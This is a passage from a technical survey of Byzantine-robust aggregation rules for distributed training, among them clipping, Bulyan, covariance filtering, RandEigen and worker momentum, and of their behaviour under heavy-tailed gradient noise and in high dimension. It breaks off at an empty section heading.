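Median-of-means does worse than the trimmed mean on light-tailed data that may be skewed. With groups of size m, the gap between the median and the mean of a group average is of order σ/m, so larger groups reduce it. But larger groups also let the same number of Byzantine participants corrupt a larger share of the groups, which adds an error of about εσ√m. The two errors balance when m is about ε^(−2/3), and each is then of order ε^(2/3)σ.

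Heavy tails need not increase the error much if the distribution is symmetric. De Juan and Mazuelas prove that median-of-means has an error of order ε for a class of symmetric distributions that includes the heavy-tailed Student's t. *Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise* (2026) cites a similar result from 2023 for other symmetric distributions. With symmetric tails, extreme values on the two sides cancel in the mean, so discarding them changes it little. Extreme values matter most when one tail is heavier, as with the density 3x⁻⁴.

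### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues wanted a definition of robustness that the median would fail. Suppose that at least (1 − ε)n of the vectors are honest and independent, and that the expected squared distance between any two honest vectors is at most ρ². They call a rule F a (ε_max, c)-robust aggregator if, for every ε up to ε_max,

E‖F − V̄‖² ≤ c · ε · ρ²,

where V̄ is the average of the honest vectors. With no Byzantine participants the right-hand side is zero, so the rule must return the exact average. The median does not.

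Centred clipping starts from a guess v, normally the previous round's output. In each pass:

1. The server computes the difference Vᵢ − v for every received vector.
2. It shortens any difference longer than a chosen radius τ to length τ and keeps its direction.
3. It averages the n differences and adds the result to v.

A Byzantine participant can therefore contribute at most τ/n to each pass, and a pass takes time proportional to nd, like averaging.

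In the earlier example, honest participants send (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a Byzantine participant sends (M, 0) for a very large M. With τ = 2 and a start at the origin, the first pass gives (0.4, 0) and further passes approach (0.5, 0). With τ = 10 they approach (2.5, 0), so a large radius gives weak protection. With any τ of 1 or less they approach the geometric median, (0.62, 0), because every difference is then longer than τ and all five vectors have equal influence.

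With a large clipping radius τ, the rule behaves like the average, while a small radius brings it close to the geometric median and its bias. For the density 3x⁻⁴, whose true mean is 1.5, repeated clipping with τ = 3 settles at 1.475 when everyone is honest. As τ shrinks towards zero, the result falls towards the median, 1.26.

The theorem for centred clipping covers ε up to 0.1. After l passes from a starting point v₀, the expected squared error is at most

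3 · (9.7ε)^l · E‖v₀ − V̄‖² + 4000ερ².

The last term is larger than ρ² unless fewer than one participant in 4,000 is Byzantine. For larger fractions, the theorem guarantees less accuracy than a single honest vector has. The proof gives a better figure if the server's starting guess v is within about ρ of the true mean and does not depend on the current honest vectors. One pass then reduces the expected squared error to 30ερ². Karimireddy and colleagues also have each participant send a running average of its gradients, which makes ρ smaller.

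The proof uses a radius proportional to ρ/√ε, the same compromise as before, and an infinite radius when ε is zero. Following the theory therefore requires knowing ε, ρ and the quality of the server's guess. In the 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy was similar for radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000. However, some of the attacks hid small changes within the honest spread, where even a small radius removes little, so the radius may still matter against longer vectors. In another test, four of ten participants sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 100 million, and clipping with τ = 100 withstood them.

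### Clipping at the source

In many training systems, each participant clips its own gradient, shortening it if it is longer than some threshold, so that a few extreme examples cannot disrupt training. Clipping helps with honest heavy-tailed noise but not with an adversary, because a Byzantine participant can skip the step.

Theorems about this kind of clipping often allow infinite variance, assuming only that the average of ‖noise‖^α is finite for some α between 1 and 2, where α = 2 is the usual finite-variance assumption. In *Distributed Stochastic Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved convergence with probability 1 for convex problems in a network with no central server. Their clipping threshold τ rises over time while the learning rate falls, so clipping eventually discards almost nothing. A server facing a fixed fraction ε of Byzantine participants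 cannot keep raising τ, because their possible influence, ετ, would grow with it.

Clipping can also prevent convergence even without noise. Suppose three participants hold different data, and at the best parameters their gradients are 4, −2 and −2. The average is zero, so training should stop there. Clipping at a threshold of 3 reduces the 4 to 3, so the average is no longer zero and the server moves away from the optimum. Gorbunov, Sadiev and colleagues (2024), in *High-Probability Convergence for Composite and Distributed Stochastic Minimization and Variational Inequalities*, avoid this by clipping the difference between each new gradient and a reference vector that gradually approaches that participant's usual gradient. Near the optimum these differences are small, so clipping no longer distorts the average.

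With their method, the number of gradients each participant needs to overcome noise falls in proportion to n, as with ordinary averaging. Heavy tails still increase the number needed. For convex problems where noise is the main obstacle, reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many gradients when α = 2, but about a million times as many when α = 1.2. Sadiev's 2026 dissertation, *From Imperfect Information to Controlled Steps*, develops this line of work and also proves lower bounds on how many gradients any method needs for non-convex problems. These results do not protect against Byzantine participants.

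Other methods discard more information about size. Normalisation gives every update the same length, and *Decentralized Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) uses it instead of clipping. Sign-based methods keep only the sign of each coordinate, as in *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise in Non-Convex Optimization* (2025). If participants sent the signs of single-example gradients in the problem with density 3x⁻⁴, positive and negative signs would balance at the median, 1.26, rather than the mean. Averaging gradients over time before taking the sign reduces this bias.

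Clipping and adaptive updates can make training worse when the noise is not heavy-tailed. In a synthetic experiment in *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025), plain averaging performed best without heavy-tailed noise, but clipping and adaptive updates did much better once the researchers added it.

### Are corruption and heavy tails one problem?

The same rules are used for both problems because in each case the server must find a centre that a small number of vectors cannot move far, whether those vectors come from an adversary or from the tail of the honest distribution. Prasad, Balakrishnan and Ravikumar proposed a unified treatment in 2019, though some constructions in the early unified work have no known efficient algorithm. Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*, reduced both problems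 to a single computation.

In this computation, the server chooses a centre and a weight for each vector to minimise the largest variance in any direction. The weights add up to 1 and none may exceed 1/((1 − ε)n), so the server can completely ignore at most a fraction ε of the vectors. To see why this works, suppose that vectors with a fraction ε of the total weight shift the mean by a distance D. They must lie about D/ε away, so they add about ε(D/ε)² = D²/ε to the variance in that direction. If the server finds weights that keep the variance in every direction at or below λ, then D is at most about √(ελ).

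Hopkins and colleagues prove that an algorithm called the filter solves this problem to within a constant factor when ε is small. It starts with equal weights, finds the direction of largest variance, and reduces each vector's weight according to its distance from the centre along that direction. It then restores the limit on the weights and repeats. An approximate solution is enough to estimate the mean with the best possible order of error under either corruption or heavy tails.

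A single algorithm can handle both heavy-tailed gradients and Byzantine participants. With heavy tails alone, the error goes to zero as the number of honest participants grows, but a fixed fraction ε of Byzantine participants leaves an error of order √ε however many participants there are.

### How heavy are the tails of real gradients?

Researchers often describe gradient noise by the tail index α of an α-stable distribution. An index of 2 gives the bell curve, an index of 1 gives the Cauchy distribution, and any index below 2 means infinite variance. Averaging helps less when the index is lower. Averaging 64 gradients reduces the spread of the noise to an eighth if the variance is finite, but only to a half if the index is 1.2.

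Simsekli and colleagues introduced a widely used way of estimating this index for neural networks in 2019. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues suggested that whether gradient noise is heavy-tailed depends on the task. Karimireddy and colleagues, citing that work, report that the noise nearly follows a bell curve in standard image recognition with large batches, while heavy tails typically occur with language tasks and imbalanced data.

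*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) applied Simsekli's method to nanoGPT, a small language model, and found heavy-tailed noise that grew in proportion to the gradient. A clipping radius that suits the start of training may therefore be wrong later. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) measured several parts of a language model with 287 million parameters. The tail index was close to 2 for the attention matrices, which combine information from different words, but between about 1.18 and 1.27 for one group of matrices in the layers that follow them. It was also low, between 1.12 and 1.25, for a small image network, so heavy tails also occur outside language models.

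These estimates do not establish infinite variance, because a finite training set has only finitely many gradients at any given parameters, and their variance is finite. The infinite-variance model can only describe how widely gradient sizes range in practice. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* also pools the coordinates of each matrix and calls its index descriptive. If some coordinates vary much more than others, the pooled values can look heavy-tailed even when each coordinate follows a bell curve.

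*Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures gradient errors at five points during fine-tuning, using batches of four examples, and compares their sizes with random draws from a fitted model with infinite variance. The comparison keeps only draws that fall within a fixed interval, so it can show whether the histograms have similar shapes, but not whether the tail continues beyond that interval.

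For a Byzantine defence, it is more useful to know whether the gradients are skewed than to know their tail index, which does not measure skew. Symmetric extremes cause much less bias than skew does.

### Training against both at once

One way to handle both problems is to deal with heavy tails on each participant's machine and with Byzantine messages at the server. Wang, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited*, do this for linear regression in which only s of the d parameters are non-zero. Each participant measures its error with the pseudo-Huber loss,

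ℓ(r) = (2/a²)(√(1 + a²r²) − 1),

where r is the difference between the observed and predicted values and a is a positive constant. For small r this is close to r², but its slope never exceeds 2/a, so one enormous error cannot produce an enormous gradient unless the inputs are also extreme. The server then takes the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean of the gradients.

With the trimmed mean and enough rounds, the distance from the true parameters is of order

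√(s ln d/(nb)) + β√(s ln d/b),

where β is the trimmed share and must be at least ε. If the server trims no more than it needs to, the effect of the Byzantine participants is proportional to ε instead of √ε. This does not contradict the lower bound for finite variance, because the vectors that reach the server no longer have heavy tails.

The theorem also requires that the inputs have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, that the regression errors have a finite third moment, and that training start from a fairly accurate sparse estimate, so it covers only moderately heavy tails. The original tension also remains in the loss, because a loss that gives less weight to large errors can have its minimum in the wrong place when those errors are skewed.

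In softmax regression, a classification model, the gradient from one example is its input multiplied by numbers between −1 and 1, so it can be heavy-tailed only if the inputs are. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove a similar guarantee for this model with the same two aggregation rules. They assume light-tailed inputs, so their theorem does not cover heavy-tailed gradients.

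## How much protection is lost in high dimension?

The error bounds for sparse regression grow only with the logarithm of the dimension d, because few of the parameters matter. Without sparsity, a large d does much more harm, even when honest gradients have light tails.

Suppose two honest vectors differ by s in each of their d coordinates. The squared differences add up to ds², so the vectors are s√d apart, which is 1,000s when d = 1,000,000. A third vector that differs from the first by 1,000s in one coordinate and matches it in all the others is the same distance from it. Krum and the medoid compare vectors only by distance, so they cannot distinguish a small difference in every coordinate from a large difference in one.

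Honest gradients always disagree slightly in every coordinate, and SGD tolerates this because the disagreements are random and largely cancel over many rounds. But with a learning rate suited to errors of size s, an error of 1,000 times s in one coordinate produces a step a thousand times too long for that parameter. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, showed that rules based on ordinary distance let Byzantine participants shift a single coordinate by an amount of order √d. Minsker's lemma for the geometric median does not rule this out, because its bound is proportional to the radius that contains the honest vectors, which is about s√d.

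### Convergence to a useless model

Krum's convergence theorem guarantees only that training reaches a region where the gradient is small. This is reassuring for a convex error function, whose gradient is zero only at a minimum, but a neural network's gradient can also be zero where the model is useless. For example, many networks have units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If a large change in the parameters makes a unit's input negative for every training example, the gradient for that unit's incoming weights is zero, so gradient descent stops adjusting them.

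In 2018 El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the effect on CIFAR-10 with a network of about a million parameters. Of the 39 participants, 18 were Byzantine, the most that Krum allows. When they exploited the leeway, Krum's accuracy fell by 33% after 1,000 rounds, and the medoid produced no useful model. A rule that averages the most tightly packed group of vectors kept its accuracy, but its test had only 11 participants and used larger batches, so the results are not directly comparable.

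In a test on MNIST with 30 honest and 27 Byzantine participants, the attack stopped after 50 rounds, but training with Krum or the medoid had still not recovered 950 rounds later. With only nine Byzantine participants, both rules still failed at the original learning rate. They withstood the attack at a fifth of that rate, but training was too slow to be useful.

In 2019, El-Mhamdi and colleagues distinguished weak from strong resilience. A rule is weakly resilient if training converges to a point where the gradient is zero. Strong resilience also requires each coordinate of the output to be within order 1/√d of an honest participant's value, on average. They suggested that weak resilience may be enough against attackers with no more computing power than the server. They estimated that, at a precision of one part in a billion, finding the most harmful vector a weakly resilient rule would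 accept takes about 10²⁰ operations per round for 100 participants and a billion parameters. At a precision of one part in a hundred, the same formula gives only 10¹³ operations, which is too few to offer much protection.

Training can also stop at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the error still falls in some directions, as at the top of a mountain pass. Random noise normally pushes training away from it. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* shows that Byzantine participants can prevent this even when the server uses a robust rule. If the aggregated gradient can be wrong by Δ, they can cancel a true gradient smaller than Δ and make the saddle point look like a minimum.

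The paper's remedy is to add random changes to the parameters, larger than those used without an adversary, and check whether the model then moves far away. Under smoothness assumptions, training ends where the gradient is at most of order Δ and the error function curves downwards by no more than order Δ^(2/5) in any direction. No algorithm that receives gradients with an error of Δ can guarantee a final gradient below Δ/2. The remedy therefore works well only if the aggregation rule keeps Δ small, and even then the model may settle in a poor local minimum.

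### Bulyan

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a rule called Bulyan to remove the leeway in single coordinates. It uses another robust rule, such as Krum, and works in two stages:

1. The server applies Krum to the received vectors, moves the chosen vector to a separate set, and repeats this on the remaining vectors until the set contains n − 2f vectors.
2. For each coordinate, the server finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

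Bulyan's first stage discards vectors that are far from the others overall. The second removes extreme values in individual coordinates of the vectors that passed the distance test. Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3 so that the selected set has at least 2f + 3 members, most of them honest. It therefore tolerates Byzantine participants only if they make up less than a quarter of the total, compared with almost half for Krum.

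The paper's theorem states that the expected difference between each coordinate of Bulyan's output and an honest participant's value is of order σ/√d, where σ² is the variance of the whole honest vector. If each coordinate has standard deviation s, then σ = s√d and the bound is of order s, which removes the leeway of 1,000 times s. The proof divides a bound for the whole vector by √d, which is justified only if the noise is spread fairly evenly over the coordinates.

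Bulyan's bound applies to each coordinate separately. If all d coordinates are wrong by σ/√d, the whole vector is wrong by σ, so Bulyan does not make the total error independent of d. The coordinate-wise median also keeps each coordinate within the range of the honest values, and it tolerates almost twice as many Byzantine participants as Bulyan. The 2018 experiments compared Bulyan with Krum and the medoid, but not with the coordinate-wise median.

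With 30 honest and nine Byzantine participants, Bulyan learned as well under the attack as an average of the honest vectors alone, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Bulyan requires at least 39 participants when f = 9, and with this minimum the server selected 21 vectors and averaged only three values in each coordinate. Averaging so few values leaves more noise in the result, so participants need larger batches. When nobody attacked, Bulyan learned almost as fast as averaging once each participant used about 24 images per round for MNIST or 36 for CIFAR-10.

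Running Bulyan with Krum takes time of order n²d, the same as Krum alone when d is large. El-Mhamdi and colleagues later combined Bulyan with Multi-Krum to use more of the honest vectors. They proved that without an attack this version progresses at about (n − 2f)/n of the speed of averaging, which is 54% with 39 participants and f = 9.

### Where the √d comes from

Suppose honest vectors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s in every direction, and n is large enough to make sampling error negligible. If a tenth of the participants are Byzantine, they can shift the median of each coordinate by 0.14s. With a million coordinates, the total error of the coordinate-wise median is then 0.14s × √1,000,000 = 140s.

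The geometric median does little better. Suppose all the Byzantine vectors are at one very distant point, and let t be the distance the median has moved towards it. Almost all honest vectors are about s√d away, nearly at right angles to the direction of movement. Each therefore pulls the median back with a force of only t/√(t² + ds²), while each Byzantine vector pulls forward with a force of one. The forces balance when

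t = εs√d/√(1 − 2ε),

which is 112s for ε = 0.1 and d = 1,000,000. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, used a similar balance to prove that the geometric median's error can be of order ε√d.

The Tukey median avoids this growth. A point's depth is the smallest number of vectors on either side of any flat boundary through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. For bell-curve data, its error is of order εs in every direction, including the direction from the true mean to the estimate, so its total error is also of order εs. The coordinate-wise median limits the error only along the d axes, and errors of εs along every axis can combine into an error of εs√d along a diagonal.

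Computing the Tukey median is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in n and d unless P = NP. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) describes the sacrifices that robustness requires in many dimensions as a long-standing "point of consternation" among statisticians. In 2016, Lai and colleagues and a second group, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, independently found polynomial-time methods with much less dependence on d. The second group's work appears in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*.

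Lai and colleagues first reduce the influence of vectors far from the coordinate-wise median. They then measure the variance in every direction and split the space into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. The ordinary average is accurate in the low-variance half, because Byzantine vectors that moved it far would also have increased the variance there. The algorithm repeats these steps in the high-variance half until one dimension is left, where it takes the median. Going from a million dimensions to one takes about 20 halvings. The error grows with √(log d), where d is the number of dimensions. The 2016 program took a few seconds on a laptop for 5,000 vectors with 500 coordinates.

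The table compares the methods on bell-curve data. It leaves out constant factors, so the figures show only how the errors scale.

| Method | Error from corruption | For ε = 0.1, d = 1,000,000 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | ε√d · s | 100s | nd |
| Geometric median | ε√d · s | 100s | nd per pass |
| Repeated halving | ε√(ln d) · s | 0.37s | Polynomial |
| Covariance-based filtering | ε√(ln(1/ε)) · s | 0.15s | Polynomial |
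| Tukey median | ε · s | 0.1s | NP-hard |

### Covariance-based filtering

The method of Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues is the filter that Hopkins and colleagues later applied to heavy tails as well. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, describe a randomised version that removes vectors instead of reducing their weights:

1. The server computes the average of the vectors and their covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction.
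2. It finds the direction with the largest variance. If this variance is no larger than honest vectors should produce, it returns the average.
3. Otherwise, it gives each vector a score based on its squared distance from the average along that direction. Only the most extreme fraction ε of the vectors get a score above zero.
4. It removes each vector with a probability proportional to its score, always removes the one with the highest score, and returns to the first step.

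Suppose a tenth of the vectors are Byzantine and lie 1,000s from the honest centre in the same direction. Their distance is typical of an honest vector, so testing each vector's distance won't expose them, but together they move the average by 100s. The variance along that direction is s² for the honest vectors alone and about 0.9s² + 0.09 × (1,000s)², or 90,000s², with the Byzantine vectors included, so the filter finds the group immediately.

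A group has to stay much closer to avoid detection. If the server accepts variances up to 2s², a tenth of the vectors can be at most about 3.5s away along a shared direction, which moves the average by 0.35s. Byzantine vectors scattered in random directions may escape the filter completely, but their effects mostly cancel. Diakonikolas and Kane emphasise that the server only has to find the false vectors that together move the average.

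The filter also removes some honest vectors. But when the variance is too large, the Byzantine vectors account for at least half of the total score, so each pass is expected to remove at least as many Byzantine vectors as honest ones. With probability at least 2/3, the filter never removes more than a fraction 2ε of the honest vectors. It has to recompute the direction after each pass because the Byzantine participants may have formed several groups.

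For bell-curve data with known covariance, the resulting error is of order ε√(ln(1/ε)) · s. If the only assumption is that the honest variance is at most s² in every direction, the error is of order √ε · s, which matches the unavoidable error for heavy-tailed data in one dimension.

### Fewer participants than parameters

Like Yin and colleagues' theorem for the median, these guarantees need more participants than parameters. For normally distributed data, Diakonikolas and Kane require n to be of order d/ε², which is on the order of 100 million participants for d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1.

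With far fewer vectors than that, honest noise can hide a Byzantine group. Suppose ten of 100 participants are Byzantine. The 90 honest vectors can vary in at most 89 directions, so with a million coordinates their variance is at least about 11,000s² in some direction, instead of s². If the server accepts variance up to twice that, the Byzantine group can move the average by about 50s. The geometric median's error is 112s, so filtering only roughly halves the error here.

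Sampling error is also large here, since even the average of the 90 honest vectors is typically 105s from the true gradient. Sampling error is about s√(d/n) and the geometric median's bias is about εs√d, so both grow with √d. The bias exceeds the sampling error only when n is more than about 1/ε², which is 100 participants for ε = 0.1 and 10,000 for ε = 0.01. In smaller systems, the geometric median is no worse relative to an honest average in high dimension than in low dimension. The bias can still do more harm in training than sampling error does, because it may point the same way in every round.

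The bounds in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* show the same limit for a complete training run. When gradients have tails no heavier than a bell curve's and each participant holds b samples, training with filtering reaches a gradient of order

√(ε/b) + √(d/(nb)).

The coordinate-wise median has a larger error bound than filtering, ε√(d/b) + d/√(nb) + √d/b. No algorithm can avoid filtering's sampling term, √(d/(nb)), because it also appears in Yin and colleagues' lower bound for every algorithm. With 100 participants, 10,000 samples each, a million parameters and ε = 0.1, filtering's corruption term is 0.003 and its sampling term is 1.

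All these calculations assume equal noise in every direction. If the noise is concentrated in a few directions, the number of those directions matters more than d. With equal noise in 100 directions and none elsewhere, the geometric median would lose a factor of about ten instead of 1,000. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) points out that the usual definition of robustness does not reflect this, because it measures the total spread of honest vectors. A definition that uses only the spread in the widest direction can improve the guarantee by up to a factor of √d.

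### Can large models use filtering?

The original method needs a lot of memory because its covariance matrix has d² entries, which would take up four terabytes for a million parameters at four bytes per entry. The server may also need up to 2εn passes. Earlier practical versions divided the vectors into blocks of about 1,000 coordinates and filtered each block separately. The guarantee then no longer holds, because a small shift in every block can add up to a large shift overall.

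The server also needs an estimate of the variance among honest vectors. According to *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025), filters typically stop when the largest variance falls below about 4.5 to 9 times the honest value. A rule in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) doesn't need this estimate, only an upper bound on f. It keeps reducing the weights of suspicious vectors until the total weight falls below n − 2f, then returns the weighted average from the pass in which the largest variance was smallest.

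*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a method called RandEigen. The server multiplies every vector by the same random matrix, which reduces the number of coordinates from d to a multiple of log d and roughly preserves distances. It then searches for the direction in which the shortened vectors vary most, and uses that direction to choose which full vectors to remove. It stops when the largest variance hardly changes from one pass to the next, so it needs no estimate of the honest variance. The running time is of order nd, apart from logarithmic factors. The paper describes RandEigen as the first method to combine this speed with an error bound independent of d, but Diakonikolas and Kane had already described nearly linear-time algorithms in 2019.

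RandEigen took about two seconds per round in tests with 100 participants and image models of about 260,000 parameters, compared with about 37 seconds for filtering in blocks. The largest test fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters, with 20 participants. Under an attack designed to defeat filtering in blocks, with a fifth of the participants Byzantine, the accuracies were:

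| Task | RandEigen | Filtering in blocks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Sentiment analysis with BERT | 92.7% | 43.7% | 44.8% |

Without an attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points compared with averaging. Computing time no longer rules out filtering for models of this size. The evidence for RandEigen's security is weaker, because the attack exploited the older methods' blocks and fixed thresholds, which RandEigen doesn't have.

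RandEigen's theorem adds little assurance for these tests. It covers only ε up to 1/12, and limits the error to √20 · (2/ε + 2) times the honest standard deviation in the direction of largest spread. This factor is 188 for ε = 0.05 and grows as ε falls. With one Byzantine participant among 20, the 19 honest vectors vary in at most 18 directions, so the bound is at least 44 times their typical distance from their average. If all the honest vectors are within that distance of their average, Minsker's lemma limits the geometric median's error to about the same distance.

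Work on larger language models mostly reduces the number of coordinates checked. *FedLNS* (2026) notes that Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean process complete updates, so their computation grows with the size of the model. It instead screens a small part of each update. This screening gives no worst-case guarantee for the coordinates it leaves out.

Another approach is to train fewer parameters. In LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, participants leave the original weights fixed. For each large weight matrix, they train two narrow matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, two narrow matrices of width eight have 65,536 parameters in total, instead of 16.8 million. This cuts d by a factor of 256 and √d by a factor of 16, and the server can check every parameter that participants are allowed to change.

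*Thermo-FL* (2026) uses LoRA but does not filter by covariance. Its server rejects unusually long updates, then compares the direction of the rest with a running average of updates it accepted earlier. The length test cannot detect a group of normal-length vectors that all point the same way, so protection against such a group depends on how good a reference direction the running average provides.

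## Why does a defence need to remember past rounds?

Byzantine vectors that look ordinary in every round can still ruin training if they are always biased in the same direction. Suppose ten of 100 participants are Byzantine, and the honest values of some coordinate follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In every round, the ten send values about σ above the honest mean. Around 14 honest participants send something higher, so the ten don't stand out. They shift the median by about 0.14σ, roughly as much as it varies by chance.

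Over 10,000 rounds, the chance errors mostly cancel and add up to about 13σ, while the shifts accumulate to about 1,400σ. Studies in 2019 found that small coordinated deviations could defeat the aggregation rules then in use.

The drift stops only when the true gradient grows large enough to cancel it. If the error function is a bowl with curvature μ, the gradient at distance x from the minimum is μx, so the model stops about 0.14σ/μ from the best parameter, which is further away when the bowl is flatter.

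### Two cases that look the same

Karimireddy and colleagues proved in 2021 that this weakness affects every rule that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds. For any such rule, there is a problem with curvature μ and noise variance σ² on which the expected error stays above its minimum by at least the order of

εσ²/μ,

however long training runs. (For t rounds, the theorem requires f to be at least 4(1 + ln t).) Without Byzantine participants, SGD with decreasing learning rates would bring this excess error to zero.

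The proof extends the earlier argument about rare extreme values, which may be genuine or Byzantine, from one round to many. We can illustrate it with two cases, each with 25 participants, a single parameter x and 10,000 rounds:

- In the first case, everyone is honest. Each gradient is μx with probability 0.975 and μx − 6.3σ with probability 0.025. The average gradient is μx − 0.16σ, so the best parameter is 0.16σ/μ.
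- In the second case, 20 participants are honest and their gradient is always μx, so the best parameter is 0. In each round, the five Byzantine participants work out at random how many extreme values 25 honest participants would have produced in the first case. That many of them send μx − 6.3σ, and the rest send μx.

The imitation fails only if some round requires more than five extreme values, which has about a one in four chance of happening in 10,000 rounds. Otherwise the server receives the same collections of numbers in both cases, so in one of them it must finish at least 0.08σ/μ from the best parameter.

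A server that tracked names could tell the two cases apart. In the first, the extreme values come from all 25 participants over time, whereas in the second they always come from the same five. The theorem covers any method whose output would stay the same if someone shuffled the names separately in every round. This includes the median, trimmed mean, geometric median, Krum and Bulyan. It also includes a server that averages its own past outputs, because it stores those outputs without recording who sent what. Centred clipping has the same limitation when participants send fresh gradients, even though it starts from the previous round's output.

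The proof uses rare, large values, unlike the small shifts in the first example. They give the worst case when we know only that the noise has finite variance. For bell-curve noise, the median's shift of about 1.25εσ leaves an excess error of only about 0.8ε²σ²/μ, but this error doesn't disappear with more rounds either.

### Why the Byzantine participants must stay the same

Recording who sent each value helps only if the Byzantine participants stay the same and keep the same names. If a different five could be Byzantine in each round, the extreme values in the second case would also come from all 25 participants, and even a server with perfect records could not distinguish the two cases. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore assume a fixed set of Byzantine participants. They suggest registering participants in advance so that an attacker cannot return under a new name.

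Dorfman and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails. Three participants trained a two-parameter model for 3,000 rounds, using the running averages described below, while the Byzantine role rotated among them. The error levelled off above its minimum at every momentum setting they tried, including one where the role changed hands in only 45 of those rounds. A participant's running average still contains what it computed while it was Byzantine, so after a full rotation the server may have no clean average left.

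### Worker momentum

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose leaves the server's rule unchanged and puts the memory on the participants' machines. Each honest participant i keeps a running average of its gradients,

mᵢ ← β · mᵢ + (1 − β) · gᵢ,

where gᵢ is its new gradient and β, the momentum, is a number between 0 and 1. It sends mᵢ instead of gᵢ, and the server aggregates the averages with a robust rule.

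A gradient from k rounds ago has weight (1 − β)βᵏ in this average. If the noise is independent from round to round, its variance is multiplied by the sum of the squared weights, which is

(1 − β)/(1 + β).

With β = 0.9, the variance falls to 1/19 of its original value, so the standard deviation falls by a factor of √19 ≈ 4.4. With β = 0.99, the variance falls to 1/199, and the standard deviation falls by a factor of about 14. A constant bias does not shrink, because the weights add up to 1.

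| Momentum β | Honest standard deviation | A constant bias of σ, in honest standard deviations | Largest bias of the median, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ | 1 | 0.14σ |
| 0.9 | 0.23σ | 4.4 | 0.032σ |
| 0.99 | 0.07σ | 14 | 0.010σ |

Byzantine participants don't have to average anything, and they can still hide inside the spread of the honest participants' running averages. But averaging over rounds makes that spread much narrower, so a deviation small enough to hide does less harm, and the server doesn't need to identify anyone. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* shows that the bound on the distance between honest running averages holds whatever rule the server uses, because it depends only on what the honest participants compute. The corresponding bound in *Fixing by Mixing* has a second term, for differences between the participants' data, that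 momentum does not reduce.

A high β also makes the average slow to respond. With β = 0.99, it reflects roughly the last 100 gradients, most of which the participant computed at older model parameters. The parameters must therefore change slowly enough for old gradients to remain useful. In the convergence theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues, 1 − β equals 8Lγ, where γ is the learning rate and L bounds how fast the gradient changes as the parameters change. Setting β = 0.99 then requires a learning rate of 1/(800L).

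The server could instead keep its own record of each participant and expel suspects. Safeguard, a method that Allen-Zhu and colleagues published in 2021, does this for non-convex problems. Its theory assumes that the noise never exceeds a fixed limit, which excludes even normally distributed noise. Karimireddy and colleagues found that it also has a practical weakness, because it applies each round's vectors before it checks their senders. A participant that has behaved well can therefore send one enormous vector and have it accepted. Training with Safeguard never recovered in the test that centred clipping withstood, in which four of ten participants sent enormous random vectors.

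### How fast does training converge?

With worker momentum and a suitable aggregation rule, the average squared length of the gradient over T rounds is at most of order

σ/√(nT) + σ√ε/√T.

The first term is the usual error of SGD with n honest participants, and it falls as n grows. The second is the error added by the Byzantine participants. If ε stays fixed, adding honest participants does not reduce this second term, but running more rounds does, so the error no longer has a floor. With 100 participants and ε = 0.1, reaching a given accuracy takes about 11 times as many rounds as it would with no Byzantine participants. Increasing n to 1,000 at the same ε reduces the number of rounds by only about 8%.

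These figures leave out a constant that can be very large. For centred clipping, the proven constant is 4,000, so the same theorem requires at least 40,000 times as many rounds, rather than 11 times as many. The result is useful for understanding how the error changes with n, ε and T, but not for planning a training run. It also assumes that all honest participants draw data from the same distribution, and it uses the definition of robustness that the median does not meet.

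*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) gives a version that covers the median, Krum and the other rules through their coefficient κ, the measure of worst-case error used in earlier sections. Without momentum, the squared gradient settles at a level of order κσ² plus a term for differences between participants' data. Momentum removes the κσ² term but leaves the other. It doesn't speed up training, because the part of the error that vanishes falls as 1/√T with or without it.

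They also prove that, without momentum, no guarantee based on κ alone can improve on the κσ² floor. Their proof constructs an artificial aggregation rule that makes the largest error κ allows, always in a harmful direction. A real rule with the same κ may do better. This matters most for Krum. With two Byzantine participants among 40, its κ is at least 1, or 20 times ε, so its guaranteed floor is far above the εσ² in the lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues.

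### What did momentum change in experiments?

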